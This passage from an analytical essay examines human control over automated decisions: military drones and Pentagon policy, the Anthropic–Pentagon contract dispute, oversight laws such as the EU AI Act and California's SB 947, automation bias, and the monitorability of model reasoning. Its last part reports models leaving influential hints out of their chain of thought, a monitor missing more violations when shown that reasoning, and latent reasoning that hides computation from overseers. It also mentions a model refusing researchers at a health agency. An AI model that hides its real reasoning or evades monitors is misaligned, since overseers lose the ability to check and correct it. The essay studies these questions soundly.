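The case for buying a module doesn't depend on these claims. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100. At a hit rate of 30%, a drone without the module costs about $1,670 per hit. A drone with the module costs less per hit if its hit rate exceeds 36%, and at 75% it costs $800 per hit. An army short of drones and trained pilots would gain even more.

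So the first premise of the competition argument, that keeping a human involved reduces performance, is true of steering by hand in the last few hundred metres. Steering is separate from approving the attack. A pilot who marks a tank and then loses the link has still approved the attack, although they can no longer call it off if a civilian car drives up beside the tank.

Fibre-optic drones instead overcome jamming by strengthening the pilot's link to the drone. They unroll a thin cable behind them, often for 10 or 20 kilometres, which a jammer can't affect. The pilot sees a clear picture and stays in control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but both armies use these drones in large numbers.

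Neither method helps much when a drone must find a target far beyond its pilot's reach. Ukraine's security service said that the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases could continue along a planned route under AI control if they lost the signal. People had selected the bases and the type of aircraft long before. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. That claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't show how often or how well the drone did this.

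Hendrycks's selection argument implies that armies will move further in this direction, and losing drones to jamming gives them a reason to. But the hit rate doesn't capture the full value of a person's judgement, because a drone that hits the wrong tank still counts as a hit. The two armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and the software may have trouble telling a soldier who is surrendering from one who isn't.

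### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A person may exercise the required judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. Designers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They needn't review certain defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those protecting ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy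 secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

A drone that follows a target its operator has marked counts as semi-autonomous, so it normally needs no such review. The directive therefore allows for both pressures against human approval. It is also the department's own policy, so its leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

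Governments have discussed international rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. At the November 2026 review conference, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

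The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

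The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The treaty would still allow a gun that shoots down missiles without anyone's approval. It would matter most for weapons used against soldiers, where both mistakes and military demand are likely to be greatest.

A hundred willing countries could write a treaty without the others, as governments did with antipersonnel mines in 1997. Russia never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the Russian threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel wouldn't bind all serious rivals either, so the competition argument's fourth premise would still hold.

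### One supplier refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies an army can also try to keep a person in the decision to fire by making that a condition of sale. Anthropic did so with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

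American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic couldn't see what the defence department did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

Anthropic still had a strong bargaining position. In February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Three rivals had lifted their ordinary safeguards to provide models for the unclassified systems.

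In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might do. He said repeatedly that Anthropic would help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The department believed that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits. Officials told Axios that they couldn't argue with a supplier over individual uses before or after an operation. They also worried that a model might refuse a task during one. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either of the disputed purposes. By that account, the dispute was about who had the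 power to decide how Claude could be used.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Three days later, when Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

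OpenAI reached an agreement the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company also refuses to let its technology direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allows the technology to be used for all lawful purposes, and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control for many attacks, so the clause prohibits less than Anthropic's did.

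OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model, which runs on remote computers under safeguards that OpenAI operates. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The argument is plausible for a jammed drone, which would lose its link to a data centre as well as to its pilot. It is less convincing for a command system that picks targets from a headquarters with a good connection, where OpenAI would have to depend on its safeguards and staff to notice this use. An internal memo attributed to Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater".

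By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI to the Defense Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that relying on one partner was irresponsible.

Anthropic challenged the penalties in court, with mixed results. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under another law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The majority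 cited, among other examples, Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a health agency. The California court had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge believed that the law required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

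Anthropic's refusal kept its own products out of a use it objected to but didn't keep the restriction in the Pentagon's contracts. A victory in court wouldn't change that, because even the California judge said the department could choose any supplier it liked. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so it could afford the loss. A firm that sold only to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

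The case fits the fourth premise well, but it doesn't fit the second, which says that buyers choose by performance. The Pentagon gave up a model whose abilities its secretary admired to get terms it preferred. Neither side produced evidence that a weapon would work better without human approval.

### Nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments had reached no such understanding about drones or missile defence.

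The statement was easier to make because the United States and China could make it by themselves. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while dozens of countries and many armed groups can build or buy attack drones.

Neither side also had much to gain from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons faster. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent. Missiles on submarines are likely to survive a first strike, so a country with them can retaliate hours later and still deter an attack. Missiles in silos allow less delay, because a president may have only minutes to launch them before they are destroyed. Even then, a machine would save a few minutes at the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

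Both governments have reason to fear that mistake, because its victims would include their own citizens. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. For nuclear weapons, then, the disadvantage of the human tie, c, is small, and its value to the governments that keep it, v, is very large. By contrast, an army whose drone hits the wrong people usually bears little of the harm.

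The statement was also easy to make because neither country had to give anything up. American policy already required a person in the loop, and China had shown no sign of wanting automatic launch. The statement is a political declaration, not a treaty, and Russia, which has the largest arsenal, took no part. It also doesn't cover the AI that may interpret warning signals or recommend a response. A president with six minutes to decide and one screen warning of an attack could be in much the same position as the Patriot crew of 2003.

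No procedure exists for checking whether a country has kept a promise to keep a person in the decision to fire. Inspectors can count silos and warheads, but they would have to examine secret command systems to find out whether software could order a launch, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system intended to launch a retaliatory strike if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Perimeter had been in service for years before Western researchers described it publicly in 1993, relying largely on accounts from people who had worked in the Soviet programme.

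## Laws that require a person to decide

A country, or a bloc such as the European Union, can require every seller of a service in its market to keep a person involved. If it enforces the requirement, the competition argument's fourth premise, that no rule binds all serious rivals, is false in that market. Compliance can be easy to check, as when an airport inspector counts the pilots in a cockpit, whereas it is hard to check whether software could launch another country's missiles.

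### How a mandate removes the advantage

Suppose two airlines fly the same route with 170 passengers per flight, and a second pilot adds $1,000 to the cost of each flight. Without a rule, an airline that drops the second pilot can cut its fares by almost $6, and its rival has to follow or lose customers. If the law requires both airlines to carry the second pilot, both pay the $1,000 and pass most of it on to passengers. A few passengers may take the train instead, but neither airline gains an advantage over the other.

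Suppose a law requires a person to make certain decisions. Involving a person costs a firm c per decision, and leaving the person out brings a penalty F with probability p. A firm that cares only about money will obey the law when p × F is greater than c, so even a huge fine has no effect if nobody ever imposes it.

These laws also work only if sellers can't avoid them by serving the market from abroad. A foreign airline still has to land at a domestic airport, but a company that ranks job applicants can run its software anywhere. The EU's AI Act therefore covers companies abroad if they intend their systems' output for use in the Union. According to the European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, this is meant "to prevent the circumvention" of the law. The authorities still have to find such a company and collect the fine, which is harder if it has no assets in Europe.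 A mandate also doesn't protect a European firm that pays for human review at home when it competes in Asia with firms that don't.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in every jet and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). American airlines must follow a similar rule.

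Long-distance airliners of the 1950s often carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as the pilots. Airlines dropped these jobs as instruments took over the work. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that the new jets of the time could fly safely without a third crew member. Regulators do allow smaller crews, but only after someone has convinced them that the aircraft is as safe with fewer people.

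Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. This could eventually lead to airliners with a single pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) hired the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether letting one pilot sleep would be as safe as current practice. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and put crews through emergencies in A320 and A350 simulators.

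Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety. In one simulation study, a pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors are less reliable, especially when someone is confused but still conscious. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask. A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their work. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot came back.

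Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work because the manufacturers hadn't given them details. They found that the case for fewer pilots is unproven, which is a weaker claim than that flying with fewer pilots would be dangerous. This makes little difference to the rule's survival, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to remove the pilot.

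AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends flights with only one pilot on board. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for some years. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) mentions strong opposition from pilots' unions, which have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers.

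The savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit for airlines unless regulators changed a second rule to let pilots work longer shifts, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's main provision on human control is Article 14, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

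- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene. A bank could comply with it and still let software reject thousands of loan applications that no employee looks at. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The Act does not cover military systems.

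None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery (the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to comply. It also wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on European business. Competition can therefore weaken a mandate by changing what lawmakers are willing to impose, even before any firm has broken it.

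Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the case and can contest the result. Having an employee review only the cases people challenge is far cheaper than reviewing every case, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know that software turned them down.

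A company could try to avoid a law on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software produces. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued instead that it only calculated scores for how likely people were to repay a loan, and that the banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that splitting the work between two companies would otherwise leave the applicant unprotected.

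Courts have also looked at whether the person played a real part in the decision. In April 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's claim that employees had reviewed its software's decisions to cut off drivers suspected of fraud. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic.

### California's ban on dismissal by software alone

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, or SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. A reviewer who finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading can block its use, and the employer also cannot use output that the reviewer fails to corroborate.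 The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), it would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes him as objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use harmless tools. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce had warned that overregulating AI could make the state less competitive. That warning is somewhat plausible for an AI developer that could move to Texas, but much less so for the grocers and retailers who joined the Chamber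 in opposing the bill, because supermarkets have to be near their customers.

Enforcement looks like the weak part. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs the firm $60, a firm weighing only the penalty would skip the review unless it expected to be caught more than 12% of the time. State officials can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, but lawmakers removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages, as earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. One provision does help enforcers. Once they show that an employer used an automated system in a dismissal, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

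The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", and the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the phrase. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the software used. If a warehouse scanner failed to record half of a worker's parcels, a manager who checks only the scanner's records will confirm the software's finding that the worker is slow.

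### Share trading, where the limits are automatic

Regulators don't always respond to a failure of automation by requiring a person to decide. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, began using new trading software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. When the market opened, that server started running an old function that didn't track which orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers. It lost over $460 million.

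That is about 1,500 orders a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares pile up on a monitoring screen that relied on people to watch it, but they couldn't tell where the orders were coming from. The technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it looks wrong or exceeds the broker's financial limits. Since 2013, American exchanges have also used price bands. In normal trading hours, shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

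These rules are also mandates, since every broker has to run the checks. Regulators kept people involved where there is time to think. Since 2017, people who design trading algorithms at American brokers have had to register and pass an exam, and EU rules require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

Requiring a person's approval would have made the product unworkable here, because a market maker (a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell) has to update its prices within a fraction of a second. In terms of the third premise, c was enormous and v, the value of the person, was close to zero at that speed.

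### Do the required people decide anything?

The main criticism of these laws is that the people they require end up approving whatever the software recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made only by software, some required officials to use their own discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. He thinks the policies may even do harm by giving agencies an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms and blame the officials overseeing them.

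In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

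Professionals do better, but less so than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
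| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, pairs of students made these errors as often as students working alone. This casts some doubt on the AI Act's two-person check, although the law requires the two people to verify the match separately. It matters less for airlines, because much of a second pilot's work, such as noticing that the first has collapsed, doesn't involve doubting a computer.

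*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the problem grows as systems improve, because people trust an accurate system more and look less carefully for its mistakes. It criticises Article 14 for offering no solution. Article 14 does require providers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness helps only modestly. Students whom Skitka's group trained to recognise the bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many events that the automated aid had failed to report.

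In practice, how much time reviewers spend on each case may matter more than their psychology. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and described the software as a simple sorting tool. If the figure is right, the doctors who signed the rejections would not have had time to read the patients' files.

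Defenders of human oversight reply that these are faults in how organisations arrange it. A law can limit how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and protect reviewers who refuse to approve a result. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that AI governance specialists want overseers to have enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to question a result. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority. An employee whose bonus depends on closing 200 cases a day has little real authority to reject the software's answer, even if the job description grants it.

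Regulators can also audit how often reviewers overrule the machine. The share of errors that reviewers correct can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers overrule it in 0.5%, they correct at most one error in ten. A high override rate is weaker evidence of good review, because reviewers may be overruling correct answers, which is how human partners came to weaken chess engines. Auditors can check by inserting cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it tested whether people would block dangerous commands.

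Green would go further and require agencies to show that their planned oversight will work before they adopt an algorithm. EASA requires something similar of anyone who wants to remove a pilot from the cockpit. Green's proposal would turn some oversight mandates into bans on the algorithm, at least for a while, because for many uses nobody has evidence that the oversight works.

### What helps a mandate last

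Airliners have kept two pilots for decades, while the EU postponed its human oversight duties before they took effect. One difference is that harm is easier to see in aviation. A crash can kill many people at once, and investigators publish the cause. A wrongly rejected job applicant usually never learns that no person read the application. Companies know what the required review costs them, so they have more reason to lobby against the rule than applicants have to defend it.

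When a law requires a licensed professional to make a decision, the profession can organise to defend that requirement, as pilots' unions have done, and its members can lose their licences for signing carelessly. California extended this kind of protection on the day Newsom signed SB 947. Another new law stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. A third, described in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), forbids lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI. Professions support such rules partly out of self-interest, and may defend a role long after it has stopped being useful.

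Liability gives the firm its own reason to keep a careful reviewer. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, because a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for what it contains. In experiments by Skitka's group, people made fewer automation errors when they expected to be held accountable for their accuracy. But liability works only if the person who is liable has the time and power to say no, and wasn't hired merely to take the blame.

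How quickly a decision is needed may matter most in the long run, because requiring a person holds a machine back more as the machine gets faster. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. This caused little delay when the vehicles were heavy steam engines limited to four miles an hour. By 1896 motor cars could go several times as fast, and Parliament exempted light vehicles from the rule. A dismissal can usually wait a day for a manager to review it, so California's requirement should remain practical however fast the software becomes. Such a requirement would be harder to sustain for small loans, since many lenders now approve them within minutes, while the customer is still on the website.

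## Reasoning in readable language: the case of GPT-6 Astra

Many language models write out their working before they answer, which gives people reviewing their decisions some idea of how the models reached them. This text is called the chain of thought, and its monitorability is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and why. The law doesn't require a readable chain of thought, and companies have had one mostly because writing in ordinary language made their models better at hard problems. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did.

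### Why a model writes out its reasoning

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, it passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the result of the one below. A model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row before it has to choose a token, however hard the question is.

A model can get round this limit by writing down intermediate results. Suppose it can manage about one multiplication per pass, and someone asks it to multiply 17 by 24, subtract 59 and multiply the result by 7. The model first writes 408, which becomes part of its input, so the next pass starts with that number at the bottom layer and can use every layer for the subtraction. It then writes 349, and finally 2,443. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down your working for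 a hard maths problem, and credits the technique with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the previous two years.

If the 100-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, it can carry out a chain of up to 100,000 steps. But every 100 steps or so, the chain has to pass through a written token, which a person can read. A system's opaque serial depth is the longest chain it can carry out between these readable points. For this model it is 100, no matter how much the model writes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends tracking this number because developers can work it out from a system's design before they train it. It complements tests of monitorability but doesn't replace them, since a model with few layers can still write misleading text.

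### How much a token carries

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information, and usually much less, because most words in a sentence are easy to predict. The internal state that produces the token might be 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. By this comparison, a model that thinks in words wastes almost everything it has worked out.

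Raw capacity can exceed usable information, though. A photograph of a printed page takes up far more memory than the words on it but gives a reader hardly any more information. Similarly, much of a model's internal state may be repetition or noise, or matter only for choosing the next word.

The model also keeps its state after choosing a token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, later passes can use the states of earlier ones, but each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. When the model works on a new token, its fifth layer can use what the first four layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what the 90th layer computed. So the bottleneck limits the length of a chain of steps more than the amount of information the model can retain.

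### Two ways to reason without text

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and doesn't write down. People call long, opaque chains of it neuralese.

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), feeds the state from the model's top layer back in at the bottom without turning it into a token. The researchers first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with internal states, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning was left.

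| Test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct with written reasoning | Correct with Coconut | Average tokens, written reasoning | Average tokens and internal steps, Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 | 8 |
| ProntoQA (simple logic) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 93 | 9 |
| ProsQA (logic that needs planning) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 | 14 |

Coconut's reasoning was much shorter on all three tests. It was much better at planning but worse at mathematics. Hao and colleagues found signs that an internal state could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one. Six internal steps raise the opaque serial depth of a 12-layer model from 12 to about 84, and the design sets no upper limit.

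A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, instead sends its state through the same layers several times before producing the next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a model with two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

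They also trained an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data. At that early stage, the looped model solved about five times as many GSM8K problems, though both scores were low and the gap was small on easier tests. The looped model used far more computing per token, so the comparison shows how much loops can improve a model of a given size, but not whether they are the best use of a given amount of computing.

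ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, later built a family of looped models called Ouro. ByteDance says the Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. If that holds for larger models, a company could serve customers with a smaller model that takes up less memory.

### Reasons to keep the text

A model that can reason with or without text could always choose to write, but that doesn't guarantee it will do at least as well as a model that has to. Training may not find the best behaviour that a design allows, and text makes the search easier in several ways. Gwern's superset proof about agents and tools has a gap for the same reason.

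A model that reasons in text can imitate, from the start, the many solutions that people have written out in words on the internet. The internet has no such examples written in a model's internal numbers. Most of what customers want, such as emails and programs, is also text, so a model that thinks in some other form has to translate its results.

Text also lets developers train quickly. During pretraining, a transformer can process all 4,000 tokens of a passage at once because the passage already exists. If developers put Coconut's internal steps between those tokens, the model would have to finish each step before starting the next, and most of the hardware would sit idle. Transformers replaced earlier recurrent networks partly because they avoided this delay.

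Recurrent depth mostly avoids it too. All 4,000 tokens can go through the first loop together, then the second, so training needs more computing but not thousands of sequential steps. This makes it easier to adopt for a company that already trains transformers. Coconut's disadvantage also shrinks in reinforcement learning, where text models also have to produce their attempts one token at a time. As companies spend more on that stage, training speed becomes a weaker reason to stay with text.

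Writing down intermediate results can also stop small errors from building up. If an internal state represents something like 408.3 when the answer is 408, the next step inherits the error. Once the model writes "408", the next step starts from the exact number. Writing the result down doesn't prevent the error if the model writes 418, but a person or the model can then spot the mistake.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep the text readable, because it helps them debug. If a coding agent deletes the wrong folder, its chain of thought may show that it misread the instructions. DeepSeek accepted a slightly lower programming score to keep R1's reasoning in one language. But companies would give up all these advantages if latent reasoning gained a large enough lead.

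### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives the best evidence on what developers give up to keep reasoning readable. Researchers trained a family of models using amounts of pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of similarly capable models.

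A company that planned to run a large model with little reasoning could instead run a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model could reach similar ability and was easier to monitor, probably because a larger model does more in each pass and so needs to write less. But the smaller model took more computing to produce an answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

The company could also spend the extra computing on making the large model think longer. The smaller model was slightly less able than a large model given that extra thinking, but much easier to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once, tested them on tasks close to their training, and did not account for the time customers spend waiting. Waiting time matters commercially, and a model that writes three times as many tokens may keep a customer waiting much longer.

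The tax also matters more when chips are scarce. If readable reasoning doubled the computing per answer, a company with a fixed number of chips could answer only half as many questions. The Russian business magazine Инк makes a similar point about firms that handle millions of requests.

It's harder to say what a company gets for the money. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. But a model's chain of thought can omit things that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

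A monitor can perform worse when it sees more of a model's reasoning. Exame also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of the model, check records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's account of the test gives neither the number of records nor the cause. The chain of thought may have offered plausible excuses for actions the monitor would otherwise have found suspicious. The value of readable reasoning, v in the competition argument, therefore depends on who reads it and how critically.

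### What OpenAI released

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Hashim writes that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model, but didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting, according to TNW (2026).

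If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't reason for thousands of steps without writing text, as an extreme version of Coconut might. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra's opaque serial depth would be at most 200, and any longer chain of reasoning would still have to pass through text. But Astra could complete a 150-step chain in a single pass, while GPT-4 would have had to write out intermediate steps.

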